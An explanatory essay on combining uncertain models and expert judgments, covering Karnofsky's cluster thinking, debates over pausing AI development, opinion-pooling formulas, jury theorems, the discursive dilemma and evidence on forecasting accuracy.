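In *Worked example of the framework used in "Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty"*, Karnofsky (2014) applies the method to an investment. Bob wants to build a new smartphone operating system and asks his friend Alice for $1,000. She uses three methods to estimate what her stake might be worth after five years.

| Alice's model | Estimate | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
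| Bob has a 1 in 10,000 chance of building a $20 billion company | $20,000 | $20 to $20 million |
| She will do about as well as similar small investors | $1,454 | $145 to $14,547 |
| Two friends who know the plan are right about it | $500 | $50 to $5,000 |

Karnofsky then combined the models and repeated the calculation with two different versions of the optimistic one. He first published only the medians and gave the means later in the comments on GiveWell's blog.

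| Version of the optimistic model | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $960 | $5,289 |
| Wildly higher estimate ($10⁵⁰), but far less certain | $896 | $5,310 |
| More robust, with an 80% chance of at least $10,000 | $6,569 | $11,674 |

Raising the estimate to far more than all the money in the world had almost no effect, but making the model more robust greatly increased both the median and the mean. If Alice wants to persuade a sceptical partner to invest, she should therefore look for better evidence that Bob can succeed rather than reasons to think his company might be even bigger.

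But the example doesn't show whether she should invest. Going by the original median, she would lose $40, but going by the mean, she would make more than five times her money. Someone who wants the highest expected value should use the mean. Karnofsky used medians because his distributions gave extreme values so much probability that the means were unrealistically high. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt objected that the example presented medians as expected values without saying so, and Karnofsky added a note.

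The result also depends on how Karnofsky combined the three models. Each model has a probability density, a curve showing how likely different values are. At each value, he multiplied the three densities and took the cube root, which gives their geometric mean, and then rescaled the resulting curve so that the total probability was 1. Multiplying without taking the root would treat the models as independent, so a piece of news used in all three would be counted three times. The geometric mean counts it once, but assumes that the models are highly dependent.

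Cotton-Barratt found two weaknesses in this method. Adding a slightly altered copy of one model can change the answer considerably, even though Alice has learned almost nothing. Adding a very vague model can also distort the answer, because taking the root spreads out the other models' curves. The mean can then rise without limit, even if the median hardly moves. Jacob Steinhardt, who did the calculations, agreed with the second criticism.

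### When the stakes really are enormous

Robert Wiblin, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thought that limiting how much large stakes can count could lead to absurd results. Suppose a donor believes that the solar system is all there is and gives a space charity five out of five for potential impact, but chooses another charity because of the space charity's other scores. Astronomers then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger than the donor believed. The space charity already has full marks for potential impact, so the donor's decision stays the same. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking improves the typical outcome but fails when the most is at stake, and may therefore make the average outcome worse. He also accepted that pure sequence thinkers can become fanatics.

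Karnofsky replied that an ideal reasoner might well leave the decision unchanged too, and he denied that cluster thinking sacrifices the average. His formula supports him if a discovery makes a guess larger without making it more reliable. But the size of the universe would be a well-established fact, and only the chance that the charity makes a difference would still be a guess. Wiblin is right that a fixed score ignores that fact.

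The philosopher Nick Beckstead gave a more everyday example, in which an action would be weird, rude and against company policy, and could also plausibly cause a nuclear meltdown. He argued that the possible meltdown should count for more than the other three objections, however certain they are. Karnofsky agreed that importance matters, but thought that uncertainty limits how much weight an argument can have. An extremely uncertain argument can matter only a little, while a moderately certain one can matter a lot if the stakes are high. On this view, the case for AI risk need not be dismissed along with the mugger's argument. Carlsmith put the risk at 5% and Soares put it above 77%. Neither figure is robust, but neither is so small that it is worrying only when multiplied by an astronomical number.

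Beckstead also questioned the averaging itself. Suppose one model values an action at 1,000, with an uncertainty of 10, and another values it at 10,000, with an uncertainty of 100. The formula gives 1,089, which is almost impossible under either model. Karnofsky defended the result because the lower estimate is much more certain. Cotton-Barratt thought that when two models give such different values with so little uncertainty, we should conclude that one of them is badly wrong. Beckstead's first instinct was to weight each estimate by the probability that its model is the right one. Large stakes can then dominate the result again. If a model that values an action at 1,000,000 has a 1% chance of being right and the alternative model values it at 10, the expected value is about 10,000.

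Which method is better depends on whether the models are mutually exclusive. Expert opinion and the record of similar charities are two imperfect views of one question, and Karnofsky had this kind of model in mind. But people will either be able to control a superintelligence or they won't. If Ana, the civil servant, thinks there is a 10% chance that they won't, she should weight the stakes of that possibility by 10%, rather than discount it further because the evidence is thin. Machine learning offers some support for Karnofsky's approach in other cases. A reader of Muehlhauser's *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) cites tests by Monteith and colleagues in which methods that blend models predicted better than a method that assumes exactly one model is correct. Those methods had plenty of past cases to learn from, which decisions about AI lack.

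Defenders of sequence thinking can also say that Karnofsky's complaints are about bad models. Suppose someone dismisses a 60-day waiting period because it will achieve nothing unless alignment research succeeds and China signs a treaty. A better model would include other possible benefits, such as exposing a dangerous AI model, which could happen even if the research fails and China refuses to sign. Carl Shulman, another commenter on Karnofsky's post, argued that estimates for two options often differ enormously because someone has looked for the largest possible benefit of only one of them. For example, they might count the effects on all future generations for one cause but not another. Karnofsky agreed that fixing this would bring the estimates closer together, but said that guesses about distant effects could still outweigh everything else. Both points seem correct. A sequence thinker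 can avoid most of the errors Karnofsky describes, but has to get more things right to do so.

### Which option is normal?

Regression to normality works only if we can tell what is normal. Muehlhauser explains why this is difficult by distinguishing two ways of predicting. An inside view works out step by step how something will happen, while an outside view ignores the details and looks at how similar things have gone. Yudkowsky thinks outside views fail for developments with no real precedent, because everyone picks a different set of cases they consider similar and gets a different answer. He would instead reason about causes and draw only rough conclusions. Hanson replies that theories are far too easy to invent, so on unfamiliar subjects we should rely on concepts that have already proved useful elsewhere.

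Muehlhauser's solution is to use several outside views, weight them by relevance, and then correct the result for anything specific that we know. He calls this model combination and adjustment. For example, a visitor to San Francisco might choose a Thai restaurant based on online reviews, a friend's advice and his own liking for Asian food. If he then eats a fruit that makes sour things taste sweet for an hour, he should ignore all three and expect the food to taste strange.

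Muehlhauser also gives an example from computing. The speed of individual processors had risen steadily for decades, so an outside view suggested that it would keep rising. Physical reasoning suggested that it would stop rising around 2005, and it stopped in 2004. One reader suspected that the physical argument only looked good in hindsight, but a researcher who checked this for Muehlhauser found that industry reports had identified the obstacles well in advance and dated them accurately. The same reports still contained speed targets that were far too high, so even people who understood the causes didn't fully act on that understanding.

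In AI strategy, people disagree about whether continuing or stopping development is the strange option. Those who want to continue can point out that companies normally develop new products without asking permission, and that worldwide bans on a technology are rare. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, starts from the opposite intuition in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She considers it basic and obvious that people who fear a machine might destroy humanity should think about not building it. She describes the alternative as building another such machine first, in the hope that it will be safe and can stop the dangerous one.

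If Ana pulls her estimate towards "normal", the direction depends on whether she means a normal action or a normal result. Continuing AI development is the more ordinary action but may lead to a far less ordinary world, while a long halt would be an extraordinary political act that kept daily life much as it is. She can still use the idea to compare particular policies. Governments routinely test medicines and aircraft before sale, so a law requiring tests of frontier models needs less unusual support than a permanent worldwide ban or a promise never to regulate.

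### Grace's unequal stakes

Grace argued in *Live disagreements with people around me* (November 2026) that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than not stopping AI too much, which would simplify the whole decision if true. She calls the stakes of over-regulation "minuscule" compared with those of under-regulation. She thinks this holds even if the rules are badly designed, because such rules will mostly just slow things down by accident. She made a similar point in 2022, when, according to Andy Matuschak's notes on *Let's think about slowing down AI*, she argued that officials can obstruct a technology without understanding it.

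Her claim depends on another in the same essay, that we would very probably restart AI development if we stopped it. She compares people who worry about never restarting to a man on fire who doesn't want to be put out in case he can never get warm again. People are unlikely to forget about AI if it would be so beneficial.

This second claim matters so much because a permanent ban could be nearly as bad as extinction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that extinction would be a loss of 100, never having advanced AI a loss of 80, and ordinary delay a loss of 0.1. A strict law lowers the chance of extinction by two percentage points, a gain of 2. If the law has a 0.1% chance of becoming permanent, the expected loss from permanence is 0.08, and Grace is clearly right. If the chance is 5%, the expected loss is 4, so the law does more harm than good.

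*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that a permanent halt is a real danger and would be worse than even a moderate risk of extinction. It claims that AI is advancing quickly because investors keep putting in more money, and that a pause would frighten markets and leave only the slow improvement of chips to drive progress. This suggests that AI would return slowly, but gives little reason to think it would never return. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* calls getting everyone to pause incredibly hard, and keeping the pause going indefinitely seems harder still. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* also accepts never building AI if the alternative is very probable extinction, which is compatible with wolajacy's view of a moderate risk.

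Grace is probably right that a ban would not last forever, but some of her opponents' arguments require only a long halt. A halt of 50 years would hardly matter to humanity over thousands of years, but most people now alive would die before it ended. Anyone who counts only the interests of people now alive, as Bostrom does in his calculation, should therefore consider such a halt very bad. So people who agree on how likely each outcome is can still disagree about Grace's claim and about the probability at which a slowdown becomes worthwhile.

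Over-regulation could also let a rival take the lead, and unintended slowing makes this more likely if only the careful companies slow down. A pause can limit the damage if it includes a way to end it. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a plan in which one company stops frontier training, moves the staff to safety work and products, and resumes training if the others don't follow. The company could lose months, but not its whole future position. However, if the leader is only a few months ahead, as Bostrom estimates, a delay of months may be enough to lose the lead.

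Grace's claim is strongest for measures that are short or easy to reverse. Nobody has shown, for example, how a 60-day waiting period would turn into a permanent ban. The claim is weakest for an indefinite halt enforced by new international bodies, where a small chance of permanence could matter as much as the intended reduction in risk. A cluster thinker would limit the weight of both the fear of a permanent halt and the fear of the harm it is meant to prevent, since neither probability is robust, and would have no reason to limit only one.

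### Deciding with several worldviews

Some disagreements about stakes can't be reduced to a common unit. In a September 2026 essay in the technology newsletter Stratechery, quoted by Reece (2026), the writer found the idea of a global regulatory regime on intelligence so repellent that he would "rather roll the dice". He added that living freely matters a lot, as well as surviving. Better estimates of the risk might not change his mind, because he is weighing freedom against safety, and there is no formula for how many lives a given amount of freedom is worth.

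In *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (2022), the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposes a method for such cases. He objects to the common practice of averaging the probabilities that different worldviews assign and then deciding. In his example, according to one worldview a student is likely to get into MIT and regret going, and according to another she is likely to be rejected but would have loved it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first gives her a 90% chance of getting in and a 10% chance of being happy there, and the second gives her 10% and 90%. Under each worldview, her chance of both is 9%. Averaging each probability first gives 50% and 50%, which multiply to 25%. The average makes applying look more promising than either worldview does, even though both imply that she shouldn't put much effort into it.

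If we instead averaged the worldviews' expected values, a worldview vulnerable to Pascal's mugging would determine every decision from then on, because its numbers would be so much larger than the others'. Rescaling all the worldviews to the same range doesn't fully solve this, because the result can depend on how we divide up the options. For example, we could count a trip to Paris as one option or as several, such as going by plane today or by train tomorrow.

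Ngo would have each worldview recommend a whole plan, and then combine the plans. In an imagined parliament, a delegate represents each worldview and gets votes in proportion to our estimate of how useful that worldview's advice has been. Delegates use their votes on the decisions that matter most to them and give way on others. Ngo judges worldviews by the usefulness of their advice rather than their accuracy because someone who never believes extreme claims will be right far more often than wrong, but one mistake may do more harm than all the correct answers did good. This is also a good argument against relying too heavily on regression to normality.

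Ngo admits that advice is harder to score than predictions, since we seldom learn how the advice we ignored would have turned out. A reader of the LessWrong version of *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* also objected that the method treats each worldview as a whole without examining its claims. The reader argued that most worldviews make strong claims about only a few things, so we should find out which of those claims conflict. Ngo agreed that this is better when there is time. An argument map is one way to do it. Ngo's method is for people who have tried this and still have to act on views they can't reconcile.

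A foundation can use Ngo's method by dividing its budget among worldviews. Open Philanthropy finds several worldviews plausible and is drawn to grants that look outstanding on some of them but not on others, so it could set aside money for each one. A government can't divide a ban this way, but it can bargain over the details. Someone who fears extinction may care most about the largest training runs, someone who wants new cures may care most about medical AI, and someone who values freedom may care most about surveillance and an end date.

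Hendrycks's proposal already contains part of such a bargain. Constantin reports that he would exempt narrow systems like AlphaFold and have companies use the pause to make existing models more secure and help patch critical infrastructure. But his pause has no end date, so the person who values freedom would probably vote against it. Adding an end date might win that person's vote but lose the vote of someone who thinks the next big training run could kill everyone, because to them a pause half as long may be worth much less than half as much.

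## Combining the judgments of several experts

People negotiating the details of a pause may still disagree about facts that affect the deal, such as how likely the next large training run is to cause a catastrophe. Suppose Ana, the civil servant, asks three experts, who answer 2%, 10% and 40%. She has to give her minister one figure, but several reasonable formulas for combining their answers give very different results.

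### Mean, median and geometric mean

| Method | How it works | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the probabilities and divide by the number of experts | 17.3% |
| Median | Take the middle answer | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Multiply the odds, take the cube root (for three experts) and convert back | 10.3% |
| Extremized geometric mean | Raise the pooled odds to a power, here 1.5, and convert back | 3.7% |

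For the geometric mean, Ana turns the answers into odds of 1 to 49, 1 to 9 and 2 to 3. Their product is 0.0015, and the cube root of that is 0.115, which converts to a probability of 0.115 ÷ 1.115, or 10.3%. Averaging the experts' log odds and converting the result back to a probability gives the same answer.

The mean is correct if Ana believes that exactly one expert has the right model and that each is equally likely to be that expert. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) also explains a procedural advantage of the mean. When there are more than two possible outcomes, only a mean (weighted or not) lets a group set the probability of each event using only its members' probabilities for that event, while keeping any opinion they all share. A chairman therefore can't change the group's probability of a catastrophe by adding other events to the agenda.

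But the mean can lose information that the experts have. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, imagines a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, another looks under the second, and neither sees anything. Each gives the bed they checked a 0.04% chance and splits the rest equally between the other two. The monster is almost certainly under the third bed, yet the mean gives that bed only 50%. The geometric method gives it 95%, because it gives more weight to very low probabilities.

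The mean also depends on whether Ana averages before or after accounting for new information. Suppose the company fixes a dangerous flaw, and everyone agrees that this halves the odds of a catastrophe. If the experts revise their answers before Ana averages them, she gets 10.4%. If she averages first and then halves the odds, she gets 9.5%. With the geometric mean, she gets 5.4% either way.

The geometric mean is sensitive to low probabilities, so one overconfident expert can dominate it. If the first expert had said 0.01% instead of 2%, the geometric mean would have fallen to 1.9%, and an answer of zero would have made it zero. With the 0.01% answer, the arithmetic mean would have fallen only to 16.7%, and the median would have stayed at 10%. The median is therefore a good choice when Ana suspects that someone has misread the question, but it also discards extreme answers that people have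 good reasons for.

### Extremizing

The geometric mean averages the strength of the experts' evidence, whereas the rule for independent arguments adds it up. If the experts know different things, the average is too timid, and Ana can extremize it:

extremized odds = (pooled odds)^*a*

where *a* is greater than 1. With an exponent of 1.5, odds of 0.115 become 0.039, or 3.7%.

Neyman uses a coin to show when a combined forecast should be more extreme than the individual forecasts. The coin's bias is unknown, and every bias is equally likely. Two experts each watch one flip and forecast the next. An expert who sees heads should put the chance of another head at 2/3. If both experts saw the same flip land heads, the combined forecast should also be 2/3. If they saw different flips and both landed heads, it should be 3/4.

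The exponent should be 1 if the experts have the same information, and equal to the number of experts if their evidence is conditionally independent. Between these extremes, the exponent is the effective number of arguments from the earlier formula. For three experts, an exponent of 1.5 implies that their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Treating the experts as fully independent would give an exponent of 3 and an answer of 0.15%.

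The formula also moves the forecast away from 50%, which makes sense only if the experts would have said 50% before seeing any evidence. Neyman instead moves it away from the experts' shared prior:

extremized odds = prior odds × (pooled odds ÷ prior odds)^*a*

Suppose all three experts started at 1%, because new technologies rarely cause catastrophes, and each then found some reason to go higher. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives the intuition that each expert has seen only part of the evidence, so all of it together should move the forecast further than it moved the average expert. With a prior of 1% and the same exponent of 1.5, Ana's answer is 28% instead of 3.7%.

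For small risks, this choice can decide the policy. Suppose a year's delay would remove a tenth of the risk. On Carlsmith's figures, the reduction that justifies a year's delay is between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. If the risk is 3.7%, the delay removes 0.37 points, which is inside that range, so the case for delay is unclear. If the risk is 28%, it removes 2.8 points, which is far above the range. Most forecasts of catastrophe are below 50%, so anyone who extremizes away from 50% out of habit will make most catastrophes look less likely. Ana doesn't know what probabilities her experts started from, and they have probably read many of the same papers, so she should leave the exponent at 1 unless she learns that they have different evidence.

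### Weights from test questions

Ana could also give some experts more weight than others. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk analysis, developed a way to set these weights by testing the experts. Each expert answers numerical questions from their own field, to which the analyst already knows or will soon learn the answers. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, which they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below, respectively.

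Cooke then scores each expert's calibration, or how well the stated probabilities match the results. Over 20 questions, the truth should fall below a well-calibrated expert's low value about once and above the high value about once. Cooke also scores informativeness, which rewards narrow ranges because the analyst learns little from very wide ones. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and it drops to zero if calibration is too poor. The group's forecast is the weighted mean of the experts' forecasts.

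This replaces reputation with a test, and it can change the combined estimate a lot. If Ana's three experts earned weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, in the order of their answers, the weighted mean would be 8.2%. With the weights reversed, it would be 27.2%. Suitable test questions are hard to find. Ana could ask what score the best model will reach on some benchmark in three months, but she can't check whether people who predict benchmark scores well are also good at judging the chance of a catastrophe.

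Ana may be tempted to give each expert extra weight on their own speciality. Dietrich and List point out that the resulting probabilities may not add up to 100%. Suppose an engineer gives three possible outcomes of a pause probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and a diplomat gives them 20%, 30% and 50%. If Ana uses the engineer's figure for the first outcome, the diplomat's for the third, and the 30% they agree on for the second, her total is 130%.

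### Delphi and IDEA

Experts sometimes disagree only because they understood the question differently, or because one of them knows a fact that the others don't. A structured discussion may reveal this, but no formula can. In the Delphi method, experts give their answers and reasons anonymously, which makes it easier to contradict a famous colleague. They then see one another's answers and reasons, and can revise their own over several rounds.

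*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 experts in late 2025. On average, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies added no new safeguards. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so these are not estimates of extinction. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts who gave similar ratings may have had different harms in mind.

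The IDEA protocol is a variant of Delphi in which the experts talk to each other. Its name stands for four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. The experts use the discussion to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and test their reasoning, not to reach a consensus. The organisers then combine the final answers mathematically.

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts to estimate how much AI helps criminals create malware. They told the experts that a criminal group would succeed 25% of the time without AI. For each of five hacking tasks of increasing difficulty, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task was the hardest its AI model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to answer alone, five to discuss and two and a half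 to revise. Their estimates were 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for models that could solve the hardest tasks. Seven experts answered every question, but the organisers had to exclude the answers of two participants who had misread what they were estimating, a mistake that five minutes of discussion was evidently too short to catch.

Discussion also affects which formula Ana should use. Dietrich and List argue for a geometric mean when experts share all their information, and for multiplication, which amounts to full extremizing, when their information is purely private. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) reports that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, often needs little or no extremizing because their forecasts have already converged. So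 if Ana's experts have exchanged their evidence and revised their answers, she shouldn't also extremize, or she will count the same evidence twice. She should also record their answers before the discussion, in case one persuasive speaker misleads everybody.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Some questions need a yes or a no rather than a probability, and panels often settle them by majority vote. In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet proved that a majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, approaching certainty, if two conditions hold:

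1. **Competence.** Each person is more likely to be right than wrong, with the same probability for everyone.
2. **Independence.** Whether one person is right tells us nothing about whether another is.

If each adviser is independently right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 65% of the time with three advisers, 75% with 11, and 98% with 101. Adding advisers helps only if each is right more than half the time. If each were right 40% of the time, a majority vote of 101 would be right 2% of the time.

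*Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) explains that secret voting doesn't guarantee independence, because advisers can still share a source of error. Suppose the published evidence on a question is sound 80% of the time, and each adviser then has a 70% chance of being right. The other 20% of the time the evidence is misleading, and each adviser has only a 20% chance. Each adviser is right 60% of the time overall, but a majority of 101 is right only about 80% of the time, and adding more advisers won't raise that figure.

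The advisers' errors are independent if we consider sound and misleading evidence separately, but the competence condition then fails when the evidence is misleading. The encyclopedia calls this a fundamental tension, because independence and competence are almost never justified together.

### The discursive dilemma

A majority can also contradict itself. Suppose three advisers agree that the government should pause AI development for two years if and only if researchers would use the time well and rivals would not pull ahead.

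| Adviser | Researchers would use the time well | Rivals would not overtake | The government should pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In the discursive dilemma, each adviser is consistent, but a majority accepts each of two premises and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) illustrates this with three judges who must decide whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant broke it, and whether he is therefore liable.

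List and Pettit also proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can always produce a complete and consistent set of judgments if it accepts every consistent combination of individual opinions, gives everybody equal weight, and decides every claim by the same rule from people's opinions on that claim alone. A group therefore has to give up at least one of these requirements. It can vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion, or vote only on the conclusion and leave the reasons open. Pettit points out in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* that the ideal of deciding by public debate doesn't determine which to choose.

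Voting on premises gives the public reasons that it can examine and that the group can be held to in later decisions. If a rival then signs a treaty, the government knows which premise to reconsider. However, List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* describes a legislature that unanimously wants to protect a natural habitat. Some members want to because it is beautiful, others because it attracts tourists or has religious significance, but most members reject each reason. Any one reason would be enough to justify protection, yet a vote on the reasons would leave the habitat unprotected. Voting on the conclusion lets people act together without agreeing why, and avoids committing the state to reasons that some citizens find offensive.

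The two procedures also lead to different mistakes. Suppose each of the three advisers has a 70% chance of judging each premise correctly, independently of everything else. If both premises are true, a vote on the premises approves the pause 61% of the time, and a vote on the conclusion approves it 49% of the time. If just one premise is true, a vote on the premises wrongly approves the pause 17% of the time, and a vote on the conclusion does so 11% of the time. Voting on the conclusion therefore suits people who fear a mistaken pause more than a missed one. For an advisory panel, the best course is probably to collect votes on both the premises and the conclusion, and to show the minister the whole table when the results conflict.

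### Questions of fact and questions of value

The advisers in the table agreed on when a pause would be right, but real advisers might not. An adviser could accept both premises and still oppose the pause because it would delay new medicines. Advisers can therefore disagree about values, such as how much delay to accept for a safer outcome, as well as about facts, such as whether rivals would overtake.

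Pooling judgments is a way to get closer to the truth, so it suits questions of fact. Condorcet's theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer, and philosophers dispute whether questions of value ever do. Suppose one official would accept a year's delay to reduce the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and another would accept it only for a reduction of a full percentage point. The average of their answers may be a fair compromise, but it isn't an estimate of anything. Expertise also matters less for questions of value. Dietrich and List note that giving competent people more weight makes sense when the aim is truth, while fairness may require equal weight for all. Test questions could show who predicts hacking attacks well, but not whose view of freedom or risk should prevail.

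Surveys often mix questions of fact with questions of value. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts who was most responsible for addressing each risk, and defined responsibility by who can act, who should act and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. Experts may know more than other people about who can act, but they have no special authority on who should. Even the severity scale contains a value judgment, since it puts a million deaths in the same category as a loss of $100 billion.

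Ana can separate the factual questions from the value questions, as the researchers in Denver did with police bullets. She would pool the experts' estimates of each effect of a pause separately, and elected officials would decide how much each effect matters, by voting or by bargaining as in Ngo's imagined parliament. If the officials can't agree, she can at least show them which versions of the pause would be best under each set of priorities.

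## How well combined expert judgment has done

Pooling experts' answers is useful only if the experts know something about the question. Anyone can test this by checking forecasts that have a date and a clear outcome, as psychologists have done since the 1980s.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

The psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), Harford asks what the word "expert" meant if experts could differ that much. Tetlock spent about two decades collecting predictions from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. They gave more than 80,000 probabilities, mostly on questions with three possible answers, such as whether a country would spend more, less, or about the same on defence.

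Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports that the experts it studied were, on average, roughly as accurate as someone who gave each of the three possible answers an equal chance. Simple rules, such as predicting that a recent trend would continue, did better. Specialists were barely more accurate in their own field than experts from other fields, and accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts looking about five years ahead.

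Tetlock also gave the experts a questionnaire about how they thought. He called those who explain most things by one big idea hedgehogs and those who draw on many smaller ideas foxes, terms he borrowed from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. The foxes were more accurate, and the hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own field. Foxes reason much as Sinick's better-calibrated acquaintances did, and their accuracy is the best-known evidence for weighing many arguments.

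However, hedgehogs also gave more extreme probabilities, and the Brier score, the usual measure of forecast accuracy, penalizes confident mistakes heavily. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose two equally knowledgeable people each pick the right side of yes-or-no questions 60% of the time. The one who always gives their pick a 60% chance scores 0.24, while the one who always gives it a 90% chance scores 0.33, which is worse than always saying 50%.

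Tetlock tested this objection and several others, including the claim that hedgehogs make bold predictions that prove right when it matters. His adjustments reduced the foxes' lead in accuracy but didn't eliminate it, and the foxes did at least as well at telling likely events from unlikely ones. But the comparison wasn't randomized, so foxes may have differed from hedgehogs in other ways. In Tetlock's next project, measures of open-minded thinking were only weakly related to accuracy.

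The economist Bryan Caplan defended the experts by pointing out that Tetlock had left out questions they would have found too easy, so his results show how well they do on disputed questions, not how much they know. Caplan also noted that the experts did far better than a group of Berkeley students who had read short briefings. He is right, but this doesn't much help someone like Ana, who needs advice on exactly the questions that experts dispute.

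### The gain from pooling

In 2011 IARPA, the intelligence research agency that later paid for the SWARM platform, began a four-year forecasting tournament between university teams. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one team, the Good Judgment Project. Its thousands of volunteers forecast events such as elections, treaties and conflicts, mostly less than a year ahead. According to *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, the project beat the average forecast of a separate control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. IARPA then dropped the other teams.

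Pooling produced only part of that lead. The project also gave volunteers about an hour of training, put many of them in teams, and had the best 2% work together as superforecasters. When combining forecasts, it gave more weight to recent ones and to people with good records, then extremized the average by moving it closer to 0% or 100%. Because the project assigned people to training and teams at random, it could establish that each modestly improved accuracy. The claim that the project beat professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information is harder to interpret. The analysts' forecasts were combined by a market and the volunteers' by a weighted, extremized average, so some of the difference may have come from the method of combining them.

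Part of the gain from averaging is guaranteed. For any question,

average of the individual Brier scores = Brier score of the average forecast + variance of the forecasts

If three people give 50%, 70% and 90% to an event that happens, their squared errors average 0.117. Their average forecast, 70%, has a squared error of 0.09, and the difference of 0.027 is the variance of the three forecasts. An average forecast therefore always does at least as well as the forecasters do on average, and it gains most when they disagree. It can still do worse than the best forecaster, and it keeps any error that they all share.

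EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. The pooled forecasts were generally well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

Adding more forecasters can also make a pool worse. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a contest between ten professional forecasters and AI forecasting programs. A pool of the ten best programs finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, a gap small enough to be due to chance, while a pool of all 274 finished 12.08 points behind. If most of the people Ana could ask know little about a question, she should ask fewer of them.

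### Experts on disputed policies

The volunteers in IARPA's tournament found out within months whether they had been right, but experts on rare accidents may wait decades. In 1975 a team led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen published the *Reactor Safety Study* for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The team built fault trees and filled them in with operating records, or with expert judgment where records were sparse. It estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The study's summary compared the danger to the public from 100 reactors with that from meteorites.

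Critics objected, and the commission asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group reported in 1978 that the method was sound but the team had greatly understated its error bounds. The data were too sparse and some of the statistics were poor. The team had also struggled to account for failures that share a cause, such as a fire that burns through the cables of several safety systems at once. The group couldn't tell whether the central estimate was too high or too low. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary, and two months later part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

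One accident doesn't refute the estimate. American commercial reactors had run for a few hundred reactor-years by then. If we take 400, the study implied about a 2% chance of a melted core in that time. A rate ten times higher would have implied about 18%, so the accident favours the higher rate by roughly nine to one. The study had also identified small leaks and operator errors as important dangers, and both contributed to the accident. The experts understood fairly well how a reactor could fail, but they were much worse at judging how far off their numbers might be.

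Roger Cooke's test questions are meant to catch this weakness, because experts whose ranges are too narrow get less weight. Abigail Colson and Cooke (2017) tested whether the weights help, using data from 33 panels that had used the method. For each panel, they set the weights with some of the test questions and scored the combined forecast on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 panels, which luck alone would produce less than once in a thousand times. An earlier check by Robert Clemen found an advantage in only 9 of 14 panels, which luck would produce about one time in five. The larger test is fairly good evidence for the weights, but Colson and Cooke scored them on questions much like the ones they used to set them.

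Knowledge of a field can also add little to forecast accuracy. In 2023 the Forecasting Collaborative, a large group of social scientists, published a test of its own members. Teams received past data on topics including political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias in the United States, and forecast monthly values for the following year. In the first round, 86 teams made 359 forecasts. Six months later, 120 teams made 546 more with newer data. On average, the teams' forecasts were no more accurate than simple statistical models, such as a historical average or a straight line through past values, or than the pooled guesses of 802 members of the public.

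Teams were more accurate when they had expertise in the particular subject, included members from several disciplines, used simpler models and relied more on past data. The forecast period began in the first months of the Covid pandemic, when it was hard to predict anything about society. But a slowdown of AI would also be an unusual time, so there is little reason to expect better forecasts then.

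### The persuasion tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. For four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast dangers from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. They worked together and had incentives to write persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. The experts put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the superforecasters at 1%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. For extinction caused by AI, the median forecast was about 3% among experts and 0.4% among superforecasters.

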